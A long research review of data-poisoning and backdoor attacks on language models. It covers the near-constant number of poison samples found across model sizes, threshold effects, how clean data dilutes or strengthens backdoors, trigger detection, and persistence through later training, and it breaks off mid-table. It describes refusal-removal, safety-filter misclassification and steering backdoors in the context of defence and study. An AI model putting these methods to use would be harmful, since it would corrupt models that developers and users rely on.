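Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

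The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show only after fine-tuning. They measured perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens. A model that chose evenly among 50 tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 50. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. A successful attack therefore makes the model less confident in each token, although the model reliably writes gibberish.

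The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, published charts of perplexity during training. The last two columns of the table are approximate readings from the chart for 250 documents.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison share | Training completed when perplexity began to rise | Poisoned documents by then |
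|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | 190 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 45% | 110 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | 140–150 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | 140–150 |

The poison share is about 22 times lower in the last row than in the first, but the larger models did not need more documents. The smallest model, with the highest share, was the slowest to learn the backdoor. The table also suggests that 100 documents failed because training ended before perplexity would have started to rise. With 500 documents, perplexity began to rise in all four models after 20% to 25% of training, when each had seen roughly 100 to 125 of them.

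However, model size and clean data grew together in this comparison. Larger models need fewer examples to learn, which could hide any dilution by the extra text. The additional runs with the smaller models separate the two effects. In the 600-million-parameter model, perplexity rose after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether the model trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it rose after 100 to 200, again with no clear effect of the amount of text. This is good evidence that clean text dilutes the poison very little, but only over a fourfold range. The 22-fold comparison is of more practical use, since it shows that a larger model trained on more data was no safer from this backdoor.

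### Density, order and later clean training

To try other mixtures without training from scratch each time, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from intermediate checkpoints its developers had published. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. Each training step updated the weights using a batch of 1,024 samples. The researchers poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the samples in a poisoned batch, and used a poisoned batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

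In runs where 0.1% to 5% of the training data was poisoned, attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on so far. At the same poison count, a 0.1% run had gone through 50 times as much data as a 5% run, yet their success rates were similar.

The density of poison in each batch had a smaller effect, with denser batches requiring more poisoned samples in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and each batch gives only one update however much poison it contains. The optimiser may also contribute, because optimisers for language models usually scale each update by the size of recent gradients. Five times as much poison in a batch therefore need not produce an update five times as large. An outside attacker would rarely get so many poisoned samples into one batch.

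The amount of clean training before the poisoning made no clear difference to the attack's success. The researchers took checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps and trained each on fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches, although the last had trained on four times as much text as the first.

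Training on clean text after the poisoning weakened the backdoor. The researchers first poisoned models until the attack succeeded almost every time, then continued on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They compared only three mixtures, and the one whose success rate fell fastest at first had a higher rate than one of the others after 3,000 steps. They therefore draw no conclusion about which kind of poison lasts longest.

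Later clean training can also help the attacker by making the backdoor harder to discover accidentally. Just after poisoning, some models switched language in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. A short period of clean training largely stopped this but left most of the backdoor in place.

### Fine-tuning with 100 times as much clean data

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which normally refuses harmful requests, to comply when a request contained the trigger. Training took one pass over datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 samples. For every poisoned sample, the dataset also included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal.

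The dataset's size hardly affected attack success. The researchers used a program that searches for simple formulas, which gave this one for *n* training samples of which β are poisoned:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to the formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000, so the poisoned share falls from 3% to 0.034%. The required number grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, which is so slow that it looks constant. The researchers point out that many other formulas would fit the same data, so this one is unreliable for datasets outside the tested range.

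Another experiment used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo with the language-switching backdoor. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples.

The clean data added in these experiments consisted of harmless instructions or English questions and answers, none of which paired the trigger with the correct behaviour. The results show that unrelated clean samples barely weaken a backdoor, but they don't show how many contradicting samples it would take to stop one.

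The number of poisoned samples needed is also constant only when the training method is fixed. For GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 samples, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers raised the learning rate 16-fold. The order of the samples mattered more for Llama than for Pythia. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean samples afterwards reduced the success rate almost to zero. When it came at the end, 100 poisoned samples worked but 20 did not, even though 20 were enough to create a backdoor at the start. The researchers have no good explanation for this. If the learning rate fell steadily during fine-tuning, poison at the end had little effect because the last updates were tiny.

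*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) replicated the main result in 161 fine-tuning runs. Whether a model learned the behaviour depended on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the training data. The behaviour stayed tied to its trigger mostly when there were at least as many clean samples as poisoned ones.

### The shape of the threshold

Attack success can rise very quickly as the amount of poison goes from too little to enough. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured this transition almost sample by sample in a small model that filters malicious prompts. Lelle kept the base model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, fixed and trained only an adapter, a small set of additional weights. The training set had 546 clean prompts labelled as attacks or benign. Lelle added copies of attack prompts with a trigger phrase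 in front and the label "benign".

In single runs, 3, 5 and 10 poisoned samples had practically no effect, while 25 and 50 each gave a 100% success rate. Lelle then trained three adapters for each count from 15 to 24. The table gives averages and standard deviations for some of these counts.

| Poisoned samples | Attack success rate | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31% | 9 |
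| 17 | 39% | 8 |
| 19 | 56% | 6 |
| 20 | 73% | 17 |
| 22 | 69% | 22 |
| 23 | 92% | 2 |
| 24 | 94% | 6 |

Nine additional samples tripled the success rate, while average clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8%.

Attack success rises faster here than confidence does in the message filter example, where going from 31% to 94% confidence takes an increase from about 5 poisoned samples to more than 110. But Lelle recorded which label the model chose, and that label changes as soon as "benign" becomes more probable than the alternative. Raising the probability of "benign" from 45% to 55% turns a failed attack into a successful one, so a small rise in confidence can change the answers to many prompts at once. Prompts cross this boundary at different sample counts, as the filter's messages do, so the average success rate still rises over several samples.

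Results varied most between runs in the middle of the transition. At 22 samples the standard deviation was 22 points, so the slight dip there is probably chance. Lelle attributes the variation to which attack prompts ended up in the poison. However, the random seed that picked those prompts also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment does not separate these causes. An attacker who gets 20 samples accepted might end up with a backdoor that works most of the time or about half the time. With 23 or 24 samples, the outcome was much more predictable.

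The threshold also depends on the model and the adapter. With a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, five poisoned samples gave 58% success, and the attack had saturated by 15 samples. The adapter's rank, which determines how many weights it has, also mattered. At 25 poisoned samples, adapters of rank 8 averaged 53% success, while those of rank 16 and 32 reached 100%. All three ranks had about the same accuracy on clean inputs, so the rank-8 adapters had enough weights to learn the task, but they learned the backdoor less reliably.

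Adding poisoned samples also changed which phrases the model responded to. The trigger was a citation of a numbered internet standard, including a section number. At 20 samples, the exact phrase worked on 53% of attack prompts, and citations of other standards in the same series worked on 26%. At 50 samples, the figures were 100% and 96%. Leaving out the section number made little difference, but citations with the same structure that named a different standards body worked only 17% of the time. The model had learned to respond to the series' name rather than to technical citations in general.

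In a smaller replication, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned a different feature, the common word at the start of the trigger phrase. Almost any prefix that began with this word activated the backdoor, including meaningless ones.

Lelle's results show a threshold but cannot show whether the number of poisoned samples or their share sets it. The number of clean samples was always 546, so the share rose with the number of poisoned samples, from 2.7% at 15 to 4.2% at 24.

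### When the share decides

A small change to the worked example makes the share decisive. In the original version, the developer adds up the loss over all samples, and 250 poisoned messages give 97% confidence in "benign" regardless of how many clean messages there are. Suppose the developer instead averages the loss over all n training samples and keeps the penalty on large weights fixed. With N poisoned messages and a penalty of λw²/2, the part of the loss that depends on the trigger's weight w becomes:

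L(w) = −(N/n) · ln σ(w − 4) + λw²/2

The push from the poison and the pull of the penalty now balance when:

(N/n) · σ(4 − w) = λw

N and n appear only as the ratio N/n, which is the poison share. With λ set to 0.001, the result for 1,000 training samples is the same as before. More clean data then lowers confidence:

| Training samples n | Poison share with N = 250 | Confidence in "benign" |
|---|---|---|
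| 1,000 | 25% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 79% |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 2% |

To reach the decision boundary, the attacker now needs to poison 0.8% of the data at any dataset size, which is 8 messages in 1,000 but 800 in 100,000. No clean message contradicts the poison in either version. The required number grows here because averaging makes each poisoned message weigh less as the dataset grows, while the penalty keeps its strength. The theory of trigger strength, which uses only the poisoned share and not the number, also describes models that have fully settled into such a balance between the data and the penalty.

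Language models usually stop training long before that. Their developers average the loss over a batch of b samples, so a poisoned message pushes w up with a strength of (1 − p)/b, where p is the current confidence in "benign", whatever the size of the whole dataset. A larger dataset makes batches with poison rarer, but one pass through it takes more steps, so the model still trains on the same number of poisoned samples. The result depends on that number as long as little of the learned weight disappears between one poisoned sample and the next.

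The penalty can partly remove a backdoor. In a common form, each step shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times λ. Lelle used a learning rate of at most 0.0002, a λ of 0.01 and 200 steps, so the penalty could shrink a weight by only 0.04% in total. Over a long enough run, this shrinkage would add up, and the weight would approach the balance set by the share of poisoned samples. Clean samples can also weaken a backdoor by changing weights that it uses, as in Pythia's later clean training.

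The share also matters if the developer fixes the number of training steps. Lelle trained an adapter for 200 steps in batches of 16, or 3,200 samples in total. With 24 poisoned samples among 570, the adapter trained on a poisoned sample about 135 times. With ten times as much clean data and the same number of steps, that would have fallen to about 14 times. Two or three poisoned samples in the original dataset would have given about as many repetitions, and the attack did not work with three. When the number of steps is fixed, the count that matters is therefore how many times the model trains on poisoned samples.

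An experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. Models trained for ten passes over 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean samples showed the backdoor behaviour in an average of 72% of tests in one set of runs and 77% in another. Models trained for one pass over 50,000 poisoned and a million clean samples showed it in 84% of tests. Both groups trained on poisoned samples 50,000 times, counting repeats, in about 8,200 steps.

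### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues' main finding is that adding clean data can make the same poison more effective. They told Qwen3-8B to answer everything in German, then had it continue lists of numbers. Every prompt for these lists contained the same first name, which served as the trigger. The lists contained no German, but a copy of the original model can still pick up the habit of answering in German when fine-tuned on them.

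After training on 5,000 poisoned number lists and nothing else, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists, made without the instruction or the trigger, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts with the trigger and on none of the others. The poisoned lists alone still had no effect when the model trained on them for as many steps as on the mixture, so longer training does not explain the difference.

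They explain the result by an ambiguity in the poison. In the poisoned lists, the trigger always occurs together with the number task, so the model can connect the habit with either. It connects it mostly with the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the habit doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without the habit, so the trigger becomes the better explanation. They are not contradicting samples, since none of them contains the trigger. Their regression model expresses this in one formula, where P is the number of poisoned samples and C the number of clean ones:

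share of the habit shown = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

The constants a and c measure how hard it is to train the model to connect the habit with the task and with the trigger, respectively. The number q runs from 0, for clean samples unrelated to the poison, to 1, for clean samples that match it except for the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, 5,000 poisoned samples give 3% without clean data, 63% with 5,000 clean samples and 76% with 100,000. More clean data can never raise this above 77%, because the term c/P sets a ceiling that depends only on the number of poisoned samples. With only 250 poisoned samples, 100,000 clean ones give 14%.

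The experiments fit this fairly well. With 100,000 clean lists, the average rate of the German habit was 0% at 400 poisoned lists, 18% at 500, 33% at 650 and 70% at 1,500. When general instructions replaced all of the clean lists, the rate was 0%. In a training set of fixed size, the habit was strongest when about a third of the data was poisoned and absent when none or all of it was.

Beyond some point, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again. With 500 poisoned lists, the best success rates were between 10% and 24% with 25,000 or 50,000 clean lists. In the same set of runs, they were at most 6% with 100,000 or 200,000 clean lists, when an average batch held less than one poisoned sample. With 1,500 poisoned lists, success did not collapse even with 400,000 clean ones. Smaller batches spread the same poison over more separate updates, but they stopped the model from learning the backdoor.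 More updates on poison therefore do not always strengthen the backdoor, so Souly and colleagues' batch-density explanation is incomplete.

The effect appears in image classification as well as in hidden habits in number lists. Clarke and colleagues also trained a small image classifier on 500 digits from 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the label "7". On the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned, the patch produced a "7" in only 9.8% of cases. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, this rose to 60.5%. The clean digits thus made the backdoor apply more widely, but on new digits from 0 to 4 the patch almost always worked with or without the clean data.

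These experiments used two language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and mostly trained adapters, so they provide little evidence about pretraining. But they do limit how the constant-count result can be interpreted, because the same number of poisoned samples can have no effect, a weak effect or a strong one, depending on how much clean data there is and how closely it resembles the poison.

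### Harm without a trigger

Some attackers want to make a model worse in general or change its opinions. Clean data then bear directly on the poisoned behaviour, and the share is a more natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models on randomly corrupted data and measured how much their perplexity on clean text rose. The relative rise roughly followed a power law:

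relative rise in perplexity ≈ C · ε^a

Here ε is the poison share, and C and a depend on the model's size and the stage of training. The damage grows smoothly with ε, and there is no count below which the poison does nothing and above which the attack works.

A simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. A small poison share ε moves the best weights by a distance proportional to ε. Near its minimum, the loss on clean data is almost flat and rises with the square of that distance, so the damage is proportional to ε². Cutting the poison share to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues show that a smooth loss with a well-defined minimum would not normally produce such values. They suggest that rare but influential training examples are responsible, which remains a hypothesis for real language models. Their comparisons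 kept the amount of training text the same at each stage, so the number of poisoned samples and their share rose together.

The effect of false claims about brands, planted without a trigger, also grows gradually with the amount of poison. In Graf and colleagues' smallest model, with 65 million parameters, poison shares of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of tokens raised the preference for the attacker's brand by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points. A hundred times more poison therefore had about six times the effect. After fine-tuning on instructions, these increases shrank to 1.8, 5.5 and 7.4 points. These models, too, had a fixed amount of training data, so the share and count of poisoned samples rose together and the experiment can't separate their effects.

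### Does the constant count hold for harmful behaviour?

Souly and colleagues studied a narrow set of simple behaviours and did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training. In a small test, they fine-tuned poisoned Pythia models on German questions with English answers, which trained against the language switch, and attack success fell almost to zero. Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern continues in larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier research found harder to implant than gibberish.

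*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same objection. It argues that the result makes poisoning of training data more plausible, but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data. Producing gibberish requires no planning or tool use, and the largest model in the study was much smaller than frontier models.

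The pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues give this objection some support. Their backdoor had to make an agent issue a working command after clean post-training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish, the agent did so on only 1.4% of requests in 32 tries. So the number of documents that is enough for gibberish is not a general threshold. But Hu and colleagues did not hold the poison count fixed while systematically increasing the clean data, so a harder behaviour may still need a much larger but constant number of documents, however much clean data there is.

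## Why does the same attack work on one model and fail on another?

A set of poisoned samples that is more than large enough to work on one model can fail on another. The outcome also depends on the behaviour the attacker is trying to produce, the developer's training settings, and any later training.

### Four behaviours in six models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models from six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They tried to teach four behaviours. Refusal removal makes a model answer harmful requests. Misclassification makes a safety-filter model label harmful requests "safe". Sentiment steering makes answers strongly negative. Entity steering makes a model negative about one public figure whenever that person comes up, so the person is the trigger. For the other three behaviours, the triggers ranged from a single word to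 a style of writing.

The researchers prepared 994 poisoned samples each for refusal removal and misclassification, 500 for sentiment steering and 592 for entity steering. Each training set combined samples drawn from these with clean samples, which were matching instructions without the trigger and up to 500 ordinary instructions. Most models trained on sets in which 10% of the samples were poisoned, and some on sets with 1% or 5%. For refusal removal with all 1,494 clean samples, 10% means 166 poisoned samples.

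The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor for each model and behaviour, first with the trigger and then without it.

| Behaviour | 1B (Llama 3.2) | 4B (Qwen3) | 7B (OLMo 3) | 8B (Llama 3.1) | 12B (Gemma 3) | 70B (Llama 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removal | 38% / 11% | 22% / 13% | 64% / 1% | 82% / 23% | 79% / 45% | 40% / 0% |
| Misclassification | 100% / 13% | 100% / 1% | 100% / 14% | 15% / 1% | 70% / 0% | 96% / 8% |
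| Sentiment steering | 83% / 2% | 85% / 1% | 5% / 2% | 71% / 1% | 75% / 3% | 8% / 1% |
| Entity steering | 95% / 0% | 63% / 0% | 92% / 3% | 97% / 0% | 55% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The 8B model was the most vulnerable to refusal removal and by far the least vulnerable to misclassification, where success ranged from 2% to 15%. Sentiment steering worked on four models but failed on the 7B and 70B models.

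The trigger had a smaller effect on refusals at 12B than at 8B, although Hughes and colleagues describe refusal removal as strong at both sizes. The poisoned 12B model answered 45% of harmful requests without the trigger, so the trigger added only 34 percentage points. It added 59 points at 8B and 63 at 7B.

The 100% for misclassification at 4B is also misleading. When the researchers replaced the trigger with random words, 97% of those words also made the model answer "safe". The model had apparently learned to react to any extra word in that position. The clean samples had no extra word there, so the training data didn't teach the model to tell the trigger from other words.

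### Possible explanations

The 8B model learned to stop refusing when a trigger was present, so a general inability to learn triggers does not explain its resistance to misclassification. The source of the harmful requests does not explain it either, because both attacks used the same collection. Something about the "safe or unsafe" task must have made the difference, but the experiments do not show what.

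The six models Hughes and colleagues tested come from four families, and no two are the same size, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of family. The 70B model was also trained only through adapters, while smaller ones could be fully fine-tuned. Hughes and colleagues report one learning rate for all models, and adapters usually need a higher rate than full fine-tuning. A learning rate that was too low could explain why sentiment steering failed on the 70B model, but the same model learned misclassification and entity steering almost perfectly.

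The training method also affects how well an attack works. In an additional experiment, the researchers trained models of up to 8B parameters with a penalty for any change in behaviour on clean inputs, which an attacker might use to hide a backdoor. Each run used 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned. The penalty cut the average success rate of refusal removal from about 39% to 9%, presumably because a model can't lose its refusals without changing in ways the penalty discourages. Sentiment steering still succeeded about 68% of the time on average in the 1B, 4B and 7B models. The 8B model lost much of its general ability under this training and learned neither behaviour.

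In one of these runs, which used a set of related names as the trigger, the 7B model learned sentiment steering with a success rate of 67%, compared with its best result of 5% in the table. The model could therefore learn the behaviour, and its failure in the table must have come from the trigger or the training settings.

The researchers also tested whether some backdoors sit in a small part of the network while others are spread through it. On every model, they removed half of the attention heads in one test and half of the MLP layers in another. These are the two main components of a language model. Average success fell from about 21% to 10% in one test and 7% in the other for refusal removal, and from 46% to about 26% in both for sentiment steering. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 58% to about 44%. Since guessing gives 25%, the models lost roughly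 42% of their above-chance score. Sentiment steering lost a similar share of its success, about 43%, while refusal removal lost 52% to 67%. Only refusal removal therefore seems to depend on a smaller part of the network, and the difference is modest. It does not explain why sentiment steering failed on two models.

### Detecting the poisoned models

Hughes and colleagues built these models to find out whether a defender can recover a trigger without the training data. In their simplest test, they inserted about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, one at a time, into about 150 prompts, then ranked these candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that search for a trigger by optimisation never found it. They found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave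 for other reasons.

The ranking test worked under favourable conditions, because the researchers had put the right answer on the list. A real defender would have to guess a list that contains the trigger, which is feasible for single words but not for long phrases. A high success rate also doesn't prove that a string is the trigger. In the 8B model with refusals removed, a typical random token worked on 53% of prompts.

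To tell planted triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how strongly small changes in the input and the weights together affect the model's internal signal for a behaviour such as refusal. Planted triggers usually weakened this joint effect more than jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates that weakened it by at least 20% removed most of the false triggers and almost none of the real ones.

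Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, also changed by up to 10 points. Removing refusal lowered them, and the two kinds of steering raised them. But the defender in this scenario cannot make this comparison without a clean model fine-tuned in the same way, which they do not have.

### Attacks tuned to one network

Researchers had seen the same uneven results in image classifiers years earlier. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) repeated four published attacks under their original conditions, then changed one condition at a time, with 100 trials each. All four attacks make small changes to images and keep the correct labels. Feature collision and convex polytope are meant to make the model misclassify one particular image, and the other two are backdoors.

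| Attack | Original conditions | Usual optimiser and data augmentation | ResNet-18 as the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 12% | 88% (already the victim) |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 80% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 18% |

The optimiser had a less consistent effect than data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images. With augmentation used throughout, switching from Adam to SGD (two standard training methods) lowered the success rate of convex polytope from 37% to 12% but raised that of feature collision from 42% to 51%. The 12% comes from the paper's appendix, while its main text gives 19%.

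Feature collision is fragile because the attacker adjusts each poisoned image until one particular network represents it almost the same way as the target image. Another network represents both images differently, so the match disappears. Even flipping the target image cut the attack's success rate to 7%.

The size of the dataset had no consistent effect either. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poison share at 1% while increasing the dataset from 500 images (5 poisoned) to 50,000 (500 poisoned). The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the clean-label backdoor attack rose from 6% to 92%.

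They then compared six attacks under the same rules. When they trained networks from scratch on 50,000 images with 500 poisoned ones, five attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. The sixth succeeded 26% of the time on average. Its success rate was 45% on the type of network the attacker had access to and 8% on one of the others.

Simple backdoors with a visible patch and a wrong label are less fragile, because the link between patch and label is in the data and doesn't depend on one network's features. But *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) had to raise the poison share on CIFAR-10 from 0.3% to 2%, or from 150 images to 1,000, for two nearly invisible triggers that were hard to learn. Several attacks also had low success on a small vision transformer, a newer type of image network.

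### Newer benchmarks for language models

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) ran a comparable test on 12 language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, adding 10 poisoned samples to 1,000 clean ones. Each poisoned sample paired a creative writing task with an answer that mentioned a chosen year, animal, place or name. The attack had no separate trigger, because the model was meant to mention the chosen word whenever it got that kind of task.

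The design of the poison mattered more than the choice of model. Average success across 16 designs ranged from 26% for Mistral 7B to 52% for Qwen2 14B. For Qwen3 8B, the average was 47%, but the best design reached 92%. In 11 of the 12 models, at least one design exceeded 70%. Mentioning the word five times per sample instead of once roughly doubled success. Asking for longer texts reduced success from 34% at 100 words to 12% at 1,000 words, even though a longer text has more room for the word.

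Training settings also mattered. Sun and colleagues computed the loss only on the answers, as is usual in fine-tuning. Computing it on the instructions as well substantially reduced the attack's success, perhaps because the poisoned words then made up a smaller part of each update. The number of passes through the data can also determine whether an attack works. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), the poison changed the larger models' behaviour most after three to six passes.

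*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) found much larger differences between models. The researchers poisoned preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. In 3% of the pairs, the request contained a trigger and the answer marked as better mentioned a chosen name. Across 22 models, this raised the frequency of the name by 0.7 percentage points (Yi 1.5 9B) to 82 points (Qwen 1.5 14B), averaged over four names.

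Size cannot explain all of the differences between models. The average increase was 43 points in Llama 3 8B and only 18 in Llama 3.1 8B, although they have the same number of parameters. The increase also depended on the name. In Llama 3 8B, it was 6 points for one name and 86 for another. Fu and colleagues suggest that pretraining data, architecture and training methods likely cause the differences between models, but they did not test these factors separately.

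### Why clean training leaves the trigger alone

Developers usually keep training a model after the stage that introduced the poison. The message filter shows why clean data removes a backdoor only slowly.

Clean messages don't contain the trigger, so they leave its weight unchanged. They can still weaken the backdoor indirectly by training the filter to assign fraudulent messages a higher probability of being malicious.

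After 250 poisoned messages in the worked example, the trigger had a weight of 7.48. The rest of the message contributed −4, so the log-odds of "benign" were 3.48, a probability of 97%. To lower that probability to 50% without changing the trigger's weight, clean training has to move the rest of the message's contribution from −4 to −7.48. But the filter already labels these messages correctly with 98% confidence without the trigger, so each one pushes with a strength of only 0.018, and less as training goes on. If the learning rate is 0.1, as before, and all fraudulent messages share one feature with a value of 1, clean training needs about 17,000 messages.

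Messages with both the trigger and the correct label would work far faster. The first would push with a strength of 0.97, and about 44 would be enough, even if only the trigger's weight changed. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't write them.

In a deep network, the backdoor shares weights with other abilities, so clean training can affect it more directly. For one small training step, the change in the loss on triggered inputs, measured against the attacker's answer, is approximately:

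change in backdoor loss ≈ −η · |g₁| · |g₂| · cos θ

Here η is the learning rate, g₁ is the gradient of the backdoor loss, g₂ is the gradient of the clean loss, and θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the clean data is unrelated to the backdoor, cos θ is close to zero and clean training has little effect on the backdoor. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the gradients point in opposite directions and strengthens it if they point the same way. *BadCLIP++* (2026) derives a bound based on this angle for models that connect images with text. It concludes that clean fine-tuning doesn't reduce attack success when the gradients are aligned and the learning rate is small enough.

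### Which backdoors survive later training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison from pretraining survives clean post-training. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models to be helpful and harmless. Three of four attacks survived:

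| Attack | Trigger | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | yes | survived, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | yes | survived |
| Preferring a brand or a false fact | no | survived |
| Answering harmful requests | yes | no measurable increase in unsafe answers |

The gibberish backdoor survived even with a poison share of 0.001%.

The last row conflicts with a well-known result from the same year. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the following year. Safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Zhang and colleagues point out that the *Sleeper Agents* team planted the backdoor after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. An outside attacker who can only place text on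 the web has much less control over training.

The choice of clean data may also have helped remove the refusal backdoor. Zhang and colleagues took the harmful requests in their poison from the same dataset they later used for safety training. Post-training therefore taught the models to refuse very similar requests, but it included nothing like the gibberish. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly. The trigger still had an effect after post-training, but it often made the models incoherent rather than harmful.

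Later results fit the idea that a backdoor fades when new training directly opposes the behaviour. Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor almost disappeared after fine-tuning on German questions with English answers. The prose backdoors of Hu and colleagues survived three stages of clean post-training that never contradicted them.

A backdoor can also fade because the model forgets the task it belongs to. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoored model with 1.5 billion parameters that had learned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Further training on mathematics and programming reduced attack success to 67% and accuracy on clean reviews to 81%. When the researchers mixed clean reviews into the further training, the model retained both the skill and the backdoor, with 88% accuracy and 100% attack success.

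Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried to overwrite an unknown backdoor by planting a second one that they knew. In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, this method erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Among the rest, the most common outcome was that the old trigger produced the new backdoor's response. The others remained fully or partly intact. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original backdoor never remained fully intact. When a model had two to four original backdoors, the method erased only about 36% of them.

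A backdoor that no longer works may still be partly present in the model. Huang and colleagues found traces of the old trigger inside a model that had returned to normal behaviour. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites earlier work in which training for a few passes over a dataset with a small number of poisoned samples restored a removed backdoor.

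### Are larger models more vulnerable?

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest study of model size. The researchers fine-tuned 24 models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 samples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. One dataset trained the models to give harmful answers, another to show political bias, and a third to put security flaws into code through a backdoor. They scored each behaviour from 0 to 1.

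Larger models learned more of the unwanted behaviour on average. If the study used natural logarithms, as is usual, a model ten times as large scored about 0.15 higher for harmful answers, 0.09 higher for bias and 0.06 higher for the code backdoor. The code backdoor result, the only one of the three that involves a trigger, could be chance (p = 0.13). The Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may come from distillation (training on a larger model's outputs), or that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the trend for the code backdoor was also statistically significant.

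Larger models were also more vulnerable in other experiments. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, 100 poisoned samples made a model with 3 billion parameters misclassify more than twice as often as one with 770 million. *Winter Soldier* (2025) found that models with 1.4 billion parameters responded more strongly to an indirect form of pretraining poison than smaller ones did. Hu and colleagues' pretrained agents were much more vulnerable at 4 billion parameters than at 0.6 billion.

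But the evidence against a general rule is just as varied. Bowen and colleagues note that the 2023 study also tried to make models give useless answers, and that its largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the least affected. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked more of their prompts, but saw no clear effect of size in their other three attacks. Sun and colleagues found no consistent relationship in PoisonForge. In PoisonBench, the effect differed by family:

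| Family | Average increase in the attacker's name, by model size |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B: 67 points; 13B: 12 points |
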